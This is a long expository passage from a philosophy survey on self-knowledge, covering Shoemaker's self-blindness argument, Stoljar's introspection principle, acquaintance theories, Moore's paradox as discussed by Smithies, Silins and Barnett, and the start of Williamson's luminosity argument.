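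Shoemaker thinks people do have reasons for these beliefs. He takes the reason to be the available belief itself, whereas Christopher Peacocke took it to be a conscious judgement. This would distinguish the person who believes it is raining from the patient with the tumour, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the first-order belief is part of the higher-order one. A reason for a belief is normally separate from the belief, as the wet pavement is separate from my belief that it has rained. Shoemaker could more easily treat one belief as a reason for the other if he said they were separate, but he would then be giving up constitutivism.

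### Do the belief and the state have to be one thing?

Parrott grants that self-blindness is impossible but denies that constitutivism follows. As Parrott presents it, Shoemaker's argument is that if mental states and beliefs about them were wholly distinct, self-blindness would be possible; since it is not possible, they are not wholly distinct. Parrott rejects the first premise, that wholly distinct states would make self-blindness possible.

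Shoemaker defends that step by comparing mental states with trees and mountains, which could exist in a world where nobody could perceive them. Parrott replies that trees can exist on their own, whereas a belief is always somebody's belief. Two things about a person may be distinct and still have to go together because of what kind of person she is. For example, a person fluent in French who clearly hears the words *il pleut* and pays attention will understand them. Her fluency explains why she can't hear the words without understanding them, even though the understanding isn't part of the sound. Rationality might similarly explain why a rational person can't have beliefs without being able to know about them.

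The University of Notre Dame guide raises a similar problem about George. Shoemaker considers only people who have the concept of belief, and perhaps nobody can have this concept without first-person access to their beliefs. George would then be impossible because of what it takes to have the concept, which would show nothing about belief itself. Part of the difficulty is the word "distinct". *Introspection and Distinctness* observes that Armstrong and Shoemaker both based their theories on claims about whether introspective beliefs are distinct from the states they are about, but that the relevant sense of the word is notoriously hard to define.

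Parrott also tries to explain why rationality requires first-person access. He imagines noticing that he keeps checking his locks and looking over his shoulder, and inferring that he believes his neighbourhood is unsafe. His behaviour is good evidence that he has this belief, but it is no evidence that the neighbourhood is unsafe. For all he has learned, he might have no good reason for the belief and might reject it if he thought about it. Parrott thinks that a rational person can't always relate to her own beliefs in this way, because she must take them to depend on her reasons. Gertler's reply to Burge seems to apply here, since a person could learn of a belief by observing herself and then give it up as soon as she found no reason for it. But Parrott's reply to Shoemaker doesn't depend on this particular explanation, only on the possibility that the explanation lies in rationality and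 not in the nature of belief.

If Parrott is right, a rational person is disposed to form true beliefs about her attitudes, but does not always form them. This makes ignorance easy to explain, because she may be tired or distracted. Constitutivists can also allow for ignorance by limiting their claim to certain attitudes or adding further conditions, but Parrott thinks this makes their explanations needlessly complicated.

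Stoljar argues that Shoemaker's own conception of rationality is too weak to rule out self-blindness. Suppose a woman consciously sees a fox, has no contradictory beliefs, and does what she thinks will get her what she wants. It does not follow that she believes she sees a fox, even if she is interested in whether she does and has no evidence against it. Stoljar would therefore add his introspection principle to the rules of rationality.

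## Does rationality require believing that you are in the states you are in?

Stoljar models his additional rule on familiar ones, such as the rule that someone who sees a fox in front of her should believe there is a fox there. In his book *The Introspection Principle* (2026), he defends the additional rule and holds that to introspect is just to form beliefs about one's conscious states by following it.

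### The principle and its conditions

Stoljar's introspection principle is roughly as follows:

> If you are in a conscious state, you should believe that you are in it, other things being equal and given certain background conditions.

There are three background conditions:

- It matters to you whether you are in the state.
- You are psychologically capable of forming the belief.
- You have no overwhelming evidence that you are not in the state.

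These conditions exclude several cases that refute stronger claims. A dog with a thorn in its paw presumably can't form beliefs about its own pain, so the principle does not apply to it. Armstrong's truck driver, if he saw the road consciously at all, had no interest in whether he was seeing it. Kate's therapist has told her that she distrusts her mother. If that counts as overwhelming evidence, Kate breaks no rule by failing to believe that she trusts her mother.

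The condition about interest also limits how much self-knowledge rationality demands. Maria, who trusts her brother but has never wondered whether she does, can be perfectly rational without believing that she believes he is honest. So a rational agent can be in a conscious state without believing that she is in it. She has the capacity to form such beliefs, and typically does so when the question matters to her. Stoljar thinks most ordinary people are rational in this sense, as long as one does not idealise rationality too much.

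The words "other things being equal" allow for cases in which all three conditions hold but rationality does not require the belief. Stoljar takes an example from Descartes. If you see a triangle, you can tell by introspection that you are seeing a triangle, but if you see a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides, you can't tell by introspection that you are seeing that and not a figure with a thousand and one sides. Stoljar describes this as a limit on introspection, which seems to imply that we must know what introspection can do before we can tell which states the principle covers. It may be better to describe it as a limit on what people can recognise by sight. Someone who sees a chiliagon can rationally have no opinion about how many sides it has, so it is unsurprising that she can also rationally have no opinion about whether she is seeing a thousand-sided figure.

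Stoljar leaves open what makes a state conscious. Some philosophers count a state as conscious only if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain, while others count it as conscious if it is available to guide reasoning and action. According to Friction, Stoljar prefers an inclusive notion in the book, on which a conscious state has enough of several such features. He rules out only defining a conscious state as one the person knows about by introspection, because he wants to explain introspection in terms of consciousness.

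### Which combination does rationality forbid?

The "should" in the principle is ambiguous. On a narrow-scope reading, if you are in pain, then rationality requires you to believe that you are in pain. On a wide-scope reading, rationality requires that you not both be in pain and fail to believe that you are. Friction reports that Stoljar adopts the wide-scope reading so that his principle does not collapse into the "truth principle", presumably the rule that if something is true, you should believe it.

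On the narrow-scope reading, the fact that you are in pain requires you to believe that you are, and it is unclear why other facts would not also require belief. Yet you are not irrational if you have no view about how many coins are in your neighbour's drawer. The wide-scope reading avoids this problem because, like the rule against contradictory beliefs, it forbids only a combination of your own mental states, so it does not require beliefs about things outside your mind, such as the coins.

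On the wide-scope reading, someone who was in pain without believing it could satisfy the principle either by forming the belief or by getting rid of the pain, just as someone with two contradictory beliefs can resolve the conflict by giving up either one. But relieving a pain does not usually make a person more rational. Stoljar could reply that the principle only rules out a combination and leaves open how to escape it. Even so, the missing belief seems to be the fault in this case, and the wide-scope reading does not explain why.

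### Following a rule without checking that it applies

It might seem that you must already know that you see a fox to follow the rule "if you see a fox, believe that you see a fox". The principle would then presuppose the knowledge that Stoljar wants it to explain. Conlan and colleagues raised much the same difficulty for Byrne's rule.

Stoljar answers by comparing rationality with grammar. Most English speakers say "a big red ball" and think "a red big ball" sounds wrong, though few could state the rule they are following. They get the order right because they know the rule implicitly, and they don't need to observe first that they are about to use two adjectives. Stoljar thinks people follow the rules of rationality in the same way. For example, they can give up a contradictory belief without first noticing that they have it, although Shoemaker thought otherwise.

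The comparison does bring Stoljar's theory close to those he opposes. An implicit rule that takes a person from seeing a fox to believing that she sees one sounds like the copying mechanism that Nichols and Stich described. Stoljar also accepts that his theory has the same logical form as Armstrong's, since both use a general principle to link conscious states to beliefs about them. But Armstrong's principle is an empirical law of psychology, while Stoljar's is a norm of rationality.

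### More than a law of nature

In *Knowledge of Perception*, Stoljar argues for treating the link between being in a state and believing that you are in it as a norm, by asking what could make that link fail. His example is a father who is watching his son do somersaults in the living room and, having nothing better to do, asks himself whether he is watching his son. The father will obviously know that he is.

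Suppose this were only a law of psychology. We can then imagine a world in which the law does not hold but the father is just as rational, understands the question and takes it seriously. According to Armstrong's theory, he might not know that he sees his son, but Stoljar finds it hard to understand what would stop him from knowing it.

If the link were necessary in the strictest sense, no exception would be possible, but God could surely remove the father's belief that he sees his son and leave everything else as it was. Stoljar concludes that rationality requires the link. People can break such requirements, as when they fail to accept an obvious consequence of their beliefs, but they are to that extent irrational. He agrees with Shoemaker that a rational person cannot be self-blind, but he explains this by the nature of rationality, whereas Shoemaker's constitutivism appeals to the nature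 of the higher-order belief.

Stoljar also offers an example based on *Mastermind*, a British quiz show on which contestants answer questions about a specialist subject. A contestant who chooses Russian literature and gets almost every question wrong may not have read enough. Suppose instead that his subject is his own present mental states, and that he does just as badly with questions such as "Do you see your son?" and "Do you have a tingle in your elbow?" His wrong answers can't be due to too little exposure to his own mind. If he understands the questions and isn't distracted, Stoljar thinks we can only conclude that he is irrational. But the example doesn't rule out the explanation Armstrong would give, which is that the contestant's self-scanner has broken down.

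### Deriving Evans's observation

Stoljar (2019), in *Evans on transparency*, argues that the introspection principle explains why people can find out what they believe by attending to the world. He needs one further premise, about what makes a belief conscious. Most of a person's beliefs are not conscious at any given moment. On Stoljar's view, for a belief to be conscious is for the person to be attending to the world in a certain way, to a sufficient extent. Applied to Evans's example, the derivation goes roughly like this:

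1. Someone asks Evans whether he thinks there will be a third world war, so it now matters to him whether he believes this.
2. He thinks about armies and alliances. If he believes that there will be a war, attending to the world in this way makes his belief conscious.
3. Rationality requires him to believe that he is in a conscious state if he is in one, given the background conditions.
4. So if he is rational, he believes that he believes there will be a war.

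Evans looks outward at every stage and never has to search his mind. Byrne would agree, but he thinks Evans infers "I believe that there will be a war" from the premise "there will be a war". In Stoljar's account, thinking about armies puts Evans into a conscious state, and his self-ascription is a response to that state rather than an inference from that premise.

This difference lets Stoljar avoid several objections to Byrne. Valaris's character Fred only supposed that creationism was true, but by following the doxastic schema he reached the absurd conclusion that he believed it. Under the introspection principle, someone who consciously supposes something should believe that he is *supposing* it. Barnett's problem about confidence does not arise either. If I am 70 per cent confident that it will rain, I should ascribe that partial confidence to myself. And Stoljar does not have to claim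 that a future war is a reason to think I believe there will be one, a claim Boyle called mad.

The derivation's second step has a weak point. A novelist plotting a thriller might think just as hard about the same armies and alliances without believing that a war is coming. Stoljar therefore needs to describe a kind of attention that accompanies belief but not imagination, without simply calling it the kind that believers have. He also needs to explain how Evans could know that he has *no* view about a war, since lacking a belief is not a conscious state. Friction reports that the book answers a similar objection from Ernest Sosa by appealing to second-order states that concern one's total state of mind.

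### Dretske's demand for evidence

In a 2003 paper, Dretske asked how anyone knows that she is not a zombie, in the philosophers' sense of a creature physically just like a person but without conscious experience. He didn't doubt that people know this. He doubted that anything they are aware of tells them so. Stoljar restates the problem with the father and his son:

1. If the father knows that he sees his son, there must be an answer to the question of how he knows. Somewhere in Brazil a marmoset may be watching its own son do somersaults without knowing that it is, and it can't be a miracle that the father does know.
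2. The answer must be something that the father is aware of and that tells him he sees his son.
3. But nothing he is aware of tells him this. He is aware that his son is in the living room, doing somersaults. All that would still be true if he shut his eyes.

It seems to follow that the father does not know that he sees his son, although he obviously does.

Stoljar replies that someone who asks "how do you know?" may want either evidence or an explanation. J. L. Austin imagined someone who knows that there is a bittern at the bottom of the garden. Asked how he knows, he might answer "from its booming", which is his evidence, or "I was brought up in the fens", which explains how he became able to recognise bitterns. The explanation can be correct even if he is unaware of it. For example, he might have forgotten his childhood and insist that he grew up in the tropics.

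If we want an explanation of the father's knowledge, Stoljar can give one. The father sees his son, the background conditions hold, rationality requires people in that position to believe that they see what they see, and the father is rational. He need not be aware of all this, so step 2 is false. If we want evidence, the father can only repeat that he sees his son.

Dretske anticipated this answer and complained that we "can't do epistemology by stamping our feet". Stoljar agrees that it is usually embarrassing to have only the claim itself to offer, because this suggests that one has no rational basis for it. But he thinks the father has no reason to be embarrassed, because the father reached his belief by following a rule of rationality. According to Friction, Stoljar makes this point in the book by distinguishing warrant from evidence.

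Someone could object that this is still an appeal to evidence, because if rationality requires the father, when he sees his son, to believe that he sees him, the seeing must be evidence for the belief. Stoljar answers by imagining a bored archangel who implants in someone the belief that p and the belief that if p then q. Rationality now requires this person to believe q, or at least not to hold both beliefs while failing to believe q, yet he has no evidence for q. The example shows that a requirement to believe something is different from evidence for it, but it will also cause difficulty for Stoljar.

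### Acquaintance as an alternative

Many philosophers think that the father is aware of more than his son. On an acquaintance theory, whenever someone is in a conscious state, she is acquainted with being in it. Acquaintance is a direct awareness that is neither sense perception nor belief. It lets her form a justified belief that she is in the state, and she will form it if she is interested and able and has no contrary evidence. Unlike Armstrong's scanner, acquaintance can't break down, because no state is conscious without it.

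An acquaintance theorist can accept the introspection principle and explain it with the more basic principle that you should believe you are in a state if you are acquainted with being in it. Stoljar argues that we should keep the introspection principle and do without acquaintance.

Stoljar's first objection concerns belief. Acquaintance theorists usually limit their claim to states that there is something it is like to be in. A person can know by introspection that she believes Sacramento is the capital of California, but on the usual view there is nothing it is like to believe this. Some philosophers hold that beliefs do have a characteristic feel, or that we can define them in terms of judgements that do, but Stoljar finds this too controversial to build a theory of introspection on. An acquaintance theorist could instead say that people know their pains by acquaintance and their beliefs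 in some other way. Stoljar then asks what the other way is, and if it is the one he proposes, he sees no reason not to use it for pains as well. A pluralist about self-knowledge could answer that pains and beliefs need different accounts because a pain is hard to separate from one's awareness of it. So the objection has force mainly for those who want a single theory.

A further objection concerns creatures that, in Jeremy Bentham's phrase, can suffer but can't reason. Suppose an animal feels pain but can't think about its own mind. If the acquaintance theory is true, the animal is acquainted with its pain, so it is in a position to form a justified belief that it is in pain. Stoljar takes this to mean that it has a good reason to form the belief. It has no reason not to, and anyone with a good reason to believe something and no reason not to ought to believe it. So the animal ought to believe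 that it is in pain. But it can't, and Stoljar thinks it makes no sense to say that a creature ought to believe something if it couldn't believe that or anything like it.

Acquaintance theorists could deny that "ought" implies "can" for belief, though Stoljar counts this against their view. They could also say that acquaintance gives a creature a reason only if some further enabling condition holds. Stoljar doubts that they can find one, because if the condition is that the creature follows the introspection principle, they have adopted his theory. But they could use a simpler condition. Looking at a thermometer that shows 39 degrees doesn't give a toddler a reason to believe that she has a fever, because she doesn't understand fevers or thermometers. Similarly, acquaintance with pain might give a reason only to creatures that have the concept of pain. Stoljar's own background conditions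 include being able to form the belief, so he can hardly object to a similar condition in their theory.

Acquaintance theorists also accuse Stoljar of making introspection too sophisticated, since on his view only creatures that follow principles of rationality can introspect. He replies that beliefs about one's own mind require concepts on any theory, and that following the principles need not involve conscious reasoning, just as a small child can follow the rules of a language without consciously reasoning about them.

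### Do memory and attention reveal an inner awareness?

If Stoljar can explain introspection without acquaintance, defenders of acquaintance need another argument that it exists. Giustina, in *Nature Does Not Yet Say No to Inner Awareness*, defends two, one of which goes back to Dignāga, a Buddhist philosopher of the fifth and sixth centuries. You can recall last night's concert, and also your experience of it, such as how the music sounded to you and the elation you felt. But you can recall an event in this first-hand way only if you were aware of it at the time. You cannot recall a car accident this way, for example, if you did not see or hear it. So you must have been aware of your experience of the concert while you were having it, and the same goes for any other conscious experience.

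Stoljar agrees with Giustina that to remember the accident you must have been aware of it, but he denies that the same holds for remembering the experience of witnessing it. It may be enough that the experience felt a certain way to you, which he thinks is possible without your being aware of undergoing it. Defenders of acquaintance will probably say that such a feeling is already a kind of awareness, in which case the memory argument does little to settle the matter.

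Giustina's other argument is about attention. You can turn your attention to any of your conscious experiences, and you can consciously attend only to what you are aware of. Stoljar had objected that "can attend" is ambiguous. In one sense, I can attend to whatever is in my pocket even if I have no idea what it is, because I could find out. Giustina replies that this is the wrong sense. I would have to fly to India before I could attend to the Taj Mahal, but I need only shift my attention to attend to my headache. Acquaintance could explain this difference, but so could Stoljar's theory, on which someone with a headache normally comes to believe that they have one just by becoming interested in whether they do.

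### Does the principle explain anything?

The most serious worry about Stoljar's theory is that it only restates what needed explaining. It says that a rational person who is in a conscious state believes that she is because believing it is part of being rational. Austin's remark that people from the fens can recognise bitterns is a good explanation because we know the background. Someone who grows up there hears bitterns and learns from other people what they are. Without that background, the remark would tell us very little. Stoljar's claim that rational people can recognise their own conscious states seems to lack any such background.

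Stoljar wrote that he would not try to explain why the rule is a rule of rationality. A later talk at Stockholm University addressed whether it follows from other requirements, and he remains undecided. He points out that the rule can't follow from rules about inference or sense perception, because introspection would then not be a distinctive way of knowing. But he thinks a more basic principle might generate all the rules of rationality, including this one.

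Stoljar could say that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that nobody demands a deeper reason for avoiding contradictions. But the reason is obvious, since two contradictory beliefs can't both be true. Similarly, someone who ignores the means to her ends will fail to get what she wants. It is harder to say what is wrong with the woman who consciously sees a fox, wonders whether she does, and forms no belief about it. None of her beliefs is false, and she may get everything she wants.

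According to Friction, the book's case for the principle is indirect. Stoljar applies it to a long list of problems, including Dretske's and Evans's, and argues that a single principle that solves them all is probably true. The strength of this case depends on whether the solutions need a principle of *rationality*. Armstrong could also distinguish evidence from explanation, and reply to Dretske that a psychological law explains why the father knows he sees his son. He could derive Evans's observation too, by replacing step 3 with a law that people tend to believe they are in the conscious states they are in.

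Stoljar would answer that following a rule of rationality makes a belief justified, whereas a mere law does not. But following a rule of rationality is not always enough. The archangel's victim follows a good rule when he goes on to believe q, yet he has no justification for believing it. Stoljar can reply that this new belief is unjustified because it inherits the fault of the implanted ones, while seeing and feeling pain are not states that need justification. Conscious beliefs do need justification, however. The man who believed the fortune-teller had no justification for thinking that he would meet a stranger, yet he was justified in thinking that he believed he would. So the introspection principle must provide justification in a different way from rules about what follows from what, and Stoljar still has to explain how.

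Declan Smithies gives a more direct answer in *A Simple Theory of Introspection*, on the Brains Blog. He holds that being in a conscious state itself justifies you in believing that you are in it. Feeling warm, for example, justifies you in believing that you feel warm. This would explain why a rational person forms the belief, since she would be ignoring a good justification if she didn't. Friction reports that Stoljar regards such accounts as accepting his principle and then embellishing it unnecessarily. Smithies's theory may well face the same question about creatures that suffer but can't reason, since they feel warm too. But it does offer a reason why rationality would require the belief. Without some such reason, the introspection principle is still a plausible description of rational people, but it's unexplained why rationality requires them to fit it.

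## Does Moore's paradox show that rational agents know their beliefs?

Moore's paradox may supply such a reason. Suppose, to adapt an example from Barnett, in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore’s Paradox* (2021), that Ruth believes that her mother loves her, and has a lifetime's evidence for it. Several psychologists with excellent records test her and tell her that she doesn't really believe it. They are wrong, but she has no particular reason to distrust them. If she follows all her evidence, she will end up believing "My mother loves me, but I don't believe that she does." This seems irrational, yet it is hard to say where she went wrong unless rationality already required her to know what she believed. The general argument is:

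1. It is always irrational to believe something of the form "p, but I don't believe that p".
2. If a rational agent could be ignorant of her own beliefs, misleading evidence about them could make it rational for her to believe something of this form.
3. So a rational agent is never ignorant of her own beliefs.

### Smithies's version

Smithies defends this argument in *Belief and Self-Knowledge* (2016). Believing a Moorean sentence makes it false, but Smithies points out that this alone doesn't explain step 1, because a belief that makes itself false can still be rational. Suppose that Moore has amnesia and doesn't know who he is. He sees rain, and a reliable source tells him that someone called Moore doesn't believe it is raining. He can rationally believe "It is raining, but Moore doesn't believe that it is", even though believing it makes it false.

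Someone who believes the first-person version can work out that anyone who believes such a thing about herself is wrong. But to conclude that it is false, she also has to know that she believes it. If she can't know this, she could believe it rationally. So Smithies thinks we can explain step 1 only by assuming that rational people know what they believe.

Smithies explains how rational agents know their beliefs by extending his simple theory from feelings to beliefs. Feeling warm justifies you in believing that you feel warm, and likewise, believing that p justifies you in believing that you believe that p. You have this reason only if you believe that p, so it can't mislead you, and Smithies thinks that no other evidence can defeat it. You also have it when you are thinking about other things. For example, Smithies knows that he believes he lives in Columbus even when nothing passing through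 his mind is relevant to it.

Not every mental state justifies a belief about itself. For example, nobody can tell by introspection which rules of grammar their mind uses to process a sentence. In his 2012 paper *A Simple Theory of Introspection*, Smithies explains why beliefs are different by defining a belief as a disposition to make a conscious judgement, whereas the mind's grammatical rules are defined partly by what they do below consciousness. On this definition, the woman who judges that foreign degrees are just as good does believe it, but fails to act on her belief when she hires.

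The definition limits what the psychologists could discover about Ruth. They might have noticed that she never asks her mother for help, but according to Smithies, Ruth still believes that her mother loves her as long as she is disposed to judge that this is true when she considers the question.

Even so, it seems arrogant of Ruth to ignore reliable experts. Smithies answers by distinguishing ideal from non-ideal rationality. An ideally rational agent would respond to her belief itself, and the psychologists could not persuade her that she lacked it. Ordinary people respond to their own beliefs imperfectly, so they may do better to rely on indirect signs, including what experts tell them. Smithies compares this with logic, where an ideal agent would be certain of every logical truth, but a student whose professors all reject a valid proof might reasonably doubt it. So Ruth's Moorean belief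 can be reasonable for someone with her limitations and still fall short of the ideal.

Smithies also has to explain how someone's evidence can support a belief that she could never rationally hold. *Cogito and Moore* (Barnett 2023) adapts an example from Smithies and Ralph Wedgwood in which Stella has conclusive evidence that it will rain, but stubbornly refuses to believe it, and knows that she doesn't believe it. Her evidence supports "It will rain, but I don't believe that it will." Smithies calls such evidence "finkish", meaning that it disappears when she tries to use it. As soon as she believes that it will rain, she loses her evidence that she doesn't believe it. Ruth, unlike Stella, already has the belief in question, so on the simple theory she has a decisive reason to reject what the psychologists tell her.

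### Silins's version

In *Judgment as a Guide to Belief* (2012), Silins starts from conscious judgement instead of lasting belief. He holds that judging that p justifies you in believing that you believe that p, without your needing to rely on any other belief. Moore's paradox supports his view because the view explains what is wrong with judging a Moorean sentence. If Ruth judges that her mother loves her, she gains justification for thinking that she believes it. If she adds "but I don't believe that she does", she denies what her judgement has just given her reason to accept.

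However, Silins thinks this justification is fallible. You might judge that your flight leaves at noon and immediately realise that you never believed it. He also allows that other evidence, such as a therapist's testimony, can defeat the justification. So the psychologists' evidence might outweigh the reason Ruth gets from her judgement, and her Moorean judgement might then be justified. Silins accepts that this can happen. A nervous passenger who judges that his plane will land safely, but still can't believe it, may be justified in judging "It will land safely, but I don't believe that it will", even though he is not rational overall.

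Silins therefore accepts only a weaker version of step 1, that Moorean judgements are usually irrational, which is not enough to establish step 3. He also doubts step 3 itself, because a philosopher who thinks that beliefs do not exist could be rational and understand the concept of belief without believing that she believes anything.

Gregory (2024), in *Speaking Sense*, objects that nobody can consciously judge a Moorean sentence to be true, because someone aware of accepting both halves would have to give one of them up. Silins would then be explaining what is wrong with a judgement that nobody makes. Gregory proposes that sincere assertion, aloud or silent, justifies people in ascribing beliefs to themselves, and that it feels different from insincere assertion. But Ruth seems able to make the judgement. She might leave the clinic thinking "She does love me, and apparently I don't believe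 it", and feel no pressure to give up either thought.

### Ideal thinkers and ordinary ones

Smithies's conclusion concerns ideally rational thinkers, and Gertler, in *Self-Knowledge and Ideal Rationality* (2021), asks what we can learn from it about anyone else. She thinks that people sometimes, and probably always, learn what they believe by inference from evidence, which can mislead them. Evidence can mislead even an ideally rational thinker, since an evil demon could deceive one about the physical world. So if ideally rational thinkers are never wrong about their own beliefs, they can't be relying on evidence as people do. It is then unclear what we can learn from their self-knowledge about how much Ruth can know about her own beliefs, or how she could come to know it.

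Smithies could say that the ideal at least shows what Ruth is missing, as a complete grasp of logic would show what the student is missing. But the student can check each line of the proof, whereas it is less clear what Ruth should do. She might consider whether her mother loves her, notice that she judges that her mother does, and conclude that she is disposed to judge this. Gertler points out that this looks like an inference from a single judgement to a lasting disposition, and Smithies wanted an account of self-knowledge that did not depend on inference. Silins, however, would deny that it is an inference.

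Gertler also objects to defining belief as a disposition to judge. On a more common view, believing something also involves acting, reasoning and feeling as if it were true. People often sincerely judge that men and women make equally good leaders without acting or reacting accordingly. On this view, if Ruth is astonished whenever her mother is kind, the psychologists might be partly right about her. The simple theory would explain how she knows what she is disposed to judge, but not how she knows what she believes in the ordinary sense.

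Even if believing that p always justifies you in believing that you believe it, you may not have to form the second belief. Gertler doubts that an ideally rational thinker must believe everything she has justification to believe. Smithies partly allows for this in his 2016 paper by applying the requirement only to people who have some attitude to whether they believe that p. Ruth has such an attitude because the psychologists have raised the question.

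### Three possible requirements

Barnett distinguishes three requirements that someone might try to derive from Moore's paradox. They concern what rationality demands of you if you believe that p:

- *Knowledge*: you know that you believe that p.
- *Higher-order belief*: you believe that you believe that p.
- *No error*: you do not believe that you don't believe that p.

If Ruth accepts what the psychologists say, she violates all three requirements. If she suspends judgement about whether she believes that her mother loves her, she violates the knowledge and higher-order belief requirements but not the no-error requirement. Even the no-error requirement would make beliefs about one's own beliefs special, because people can rationally have false beliefs about almost anything else.

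Barnett rejects all three requirements, but not because of the psychologists. He points out that the same problem arises for rules that have nothing to do with self-knowledge. Suppose you believe p, p entails q, and a line of eminent logicians wrongly tells you that it doesn't. It seems you shouldn't then believe q, but few people would conclude that logic has no bearing on rationality. We might instead restrict the rule to people without such misleading evidence, or say with Smithies that ideal rationality makes no such exception. Defenders of self-knowledge requirements can say the same about Ruth, so her case alone need not make them give up the requirements. Barnett asks instead whether Moore's paradox gives them any reason to accept the requirements.

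### Can it be rational to believe what your believing makes false?

Barnett first attacks step 1, which Smithies treats as obvious. Barnett thinks it is obvious only that a Moorean belief is bound to be false and that the person can foresee this. That makes the belief irrational only if people should never hold beliefs that they can foresee would be false if they held them. He thinks this rule seems plausible because it would be foolish to *assert* something that you knew would be false if you asserted it. But people choose what to assert, and they don't usually choose what to believe. When they form a belief, they consider whether something is true, not whether to believe it.

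Barnett illustrates the difference with the example of Sylvie. An oracle whose predictions have always come true tells her that she will not now come to believe any new conjunction, meaning a claim of the form "A and B". She knows that the oracle predicts this, and she has excellent evidence that the prediction is true. These two claims entail the conjunction "The oracle predicts that I won't now believe any new conjunctions, and the prediction is true." Believing this conjunction would make it false, so it would be silly for her to press a button that made her believe it. Barnett argues that she ought to believe it anyway, because if she considers whether it is true, she has overwhelming evidence that it is. Once she believes it, she can notice that she has formed a new belief and change her mind.

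If Barnett is right about Sylvie, Ruth might also be rational in believing that her mother loves her but that she doesn't believe it. He admits that Sylvie's case is tricky and considers two ways of resisting his verdict:

- Sylvie might rationally believe both premises without believing the conjunction. But then Ruth might rationally believe that her mother loves her, and also that she doesn't believe this, as long as she never puts the two together. Moore's paradox would then not support even the no-error requirement, because Ruth could make the error without having a Moorean belief.
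- Sylvie might be in a dilemma, in which rationality requires her both to believe the conjunction and not to believe it. But then Ruth might be in a dilemma too. Even if the ban on Moorean beliefs required her to reject what the psychologists said, it would not follow that she was allowed to believe the truth about herself instead.

Smithies could also reply that Sylvie's evidence is finkish, meaning that it supports the conjunction until she believes it and then disappears, so she can never believe it rationally. But her evidence disappears only if her new belief itself gives her evidence that she has it, and Barnett is asking whether a rational agent might lack such evidence. Smithies would therefore be relying on the simple theory to defend step 1, so step 1 could do little to support the theory.

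### Is the problem only with asserting it?

If step 1 is not obvious, Smithies might still infer it from the absurdity of *asserting* Moorean sentences. Many early explanations of this absurdity appealed only to what people do when they assert something. Moore thought that someone who asserts that p implies that she believes it, so if she adds that she doesn't, she contradicts what she has implied. Followers of Paul Grice say that a speaker asserts something to make her listeners think she believes it. And if people should assert only what they know, nobody should assert a Moorean sentence, because knowing it would require believing that p, which would make the sentence false.

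Smithies objects that such explanations do not cover someone who merely thinks a Moorean sentence. He also cites Wittgenstein's example of a railway employee who announces the timetable and adds that personally he doesn't believe it. His statement isn't absurd, since the announcement doesn't express his own belief. Smithies infers that Moorean assertions are absurd because the beliefs they express are irrational.

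Barnett agrees that listeners are not essential. In one of his examples, Sadie takes an exam on which she can mark each statement as true or leave it blank. She gets a small bonus for marking a true statement and a heavy penalty for marking a false one. If Ruth took this exam and came to "My mother loves me, but I, Ruth, don't believe that she does," it would still seem irrational for her to mark the statement as true, even though she wants only a high score and isn't trying to communicate anything.

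Barnett explains this without assuming that it would be irrational for Ruth to believe the statement. If she marks it, that is evidence that she believes both halves, and if she believes the first half, the second is false. He compares Ruth to a woman who has strong evidence that she is extremely cautious, and who reads "I am extremely risk-averse" on such an exam. She believes it, but also thinks that an extremely cautious person would not risk marking it. Marking it would be evidence that she wasn't so cautious, though it would not make her any less cautious. Decision theorists call such acts unratifiable because, if you assume that you will perform one, some alternative looks better.

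If this is right, Smithies can't infer that Moorean beliefs are irrational from the fact that Moorean assertions are. Barnett's explanation also differs from Smithies's on some cases. If the penalty for a false mark were no larger than the bonus for a true one, people would mark statements that they were far from sure of, so Ruth's marking this one would be weak evidence that she believed it. If she trusted the psychologists, she could reasonably mark it as true. Smithies would say that she was still less than ideally rational. Ruth's mark hardly seems absurd in the way that Moore's sentence about going to the pictures does, which counts in Barnett's favour, but Smithies can say that non-ideal standards explain this impression.

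Barnett challenges Silins in *Cogito and Moore* by extending his own account to conscious judgement. He treats judging as a mental act, governed by the same kind of practical reasons as asserting. You may have no evidence that you are about to think of the number 36, but it is rational to affirm "I am now thinking of 36", because affirming it makes it true. Conversely, it is irrational to affirm something if affirming it guarantees that it is false. Moorean judgements would then be irrational whether or not judging that p justifies you in thinking that you believe it, so their irrationality would not be evidence for Silins's view. This argument requires that people can judge things for practical reasons, as they can assert things. That is easier to accept for the thought about 36 than for Ruth's thought about her mother, since Ruth can't just decide to judge that her mother loves her.

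### Would ignorance make a difference to what people do?

Barnett also rejects Shoemaker's claim that George, who is self-blind about his beliefs, would act like everyone else. George may be too rational to assert Moorean sentences, but other actions would reveal his self-blindness. Suppose that George believes on good evidence that it will rain, but his behaviour suggests that he is unsure. The only umbrella he can rent will open only if he did not believe, when he rented it, that it would rain. Umbrellas are cheap enough that people who are merely unsure about the weather rent them too, so George could not infer from renting one that he believed it would rain. He will probably rent it, but someone who knew that she expected rain would see that the umbrella would be useless to her. Ruth, if she trusted the psychologists, might similarly accept a cheap bet that paid out only if her mother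 loved her and she didn't believe it.

Shoemaker could answer that George can learn that he believes it will rain just by using the transparency method. Barnett rules this out by definition, because he counts any distinctively first-person method as introspection, which George lacks. But it is disputed whether someone as rational as George could lack every such method. So the umbrella example shows only that self-blindness would affect behaviour if it were possible. Barnett accepts this and concludes only that self-knowledge requirements don't follow from familiar rules such as consistency, since George seems to follow all of those. Anyone who accepts such a requirement must treat it as a further basic rule, as Stoljar does, and find other support for it.

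Smithies argues in a post on the Brains Blog that people are always in a position to know the mental states on which their justification depends. What you have justification to believe depends partly on what you already believe. Suppose that Ruth expects her mother to visit her in hospital, and that her only justification is her belief that her mother loves her. If she could have justification for thinking that she lacked that belief, she could also have justification for thinking "My mother will visit me, but I have no justification for believing that she will." Smithies holds that nobody could ever have justification for believing this, so Ruth could not have justification for thinking that she lacked the belief.

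Barnett could say, as he did about step 1, that Ruth's evidence might support even this. But he would need a new explanation of why it sounds so odd. Ruth's belief that her mother will visit doesn't make it false that she has no justification for that belief, because people can have unjustified beliefs.

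## Are there states that an agent is always in a position to know?

Smithies's claim that people are always in a position to know the mental states on which their justification depends conflicts with a well-known argument by Timothy Williamson. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson calls a condition luminous if, whenever it holds of someone, she is in a position to know that it does. He thinks that even pain is not luminous, although anyone in pain can apparently find out that she is by attending to how she feels. In a passage quoted in an MIT handout, he writes that much is in fact open to our knowledge, but "almost nothing is inherently accessible to it".

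A person can be in a position to know something without knowing it. Someone absorbed in a film may not notice that her foot hurts, but she would know if she considered the question. Luminosity is therefore weaker than self-intimation in that it does not require her to have formed a belief, but stronger in that the belief she would form has to be knowledge.

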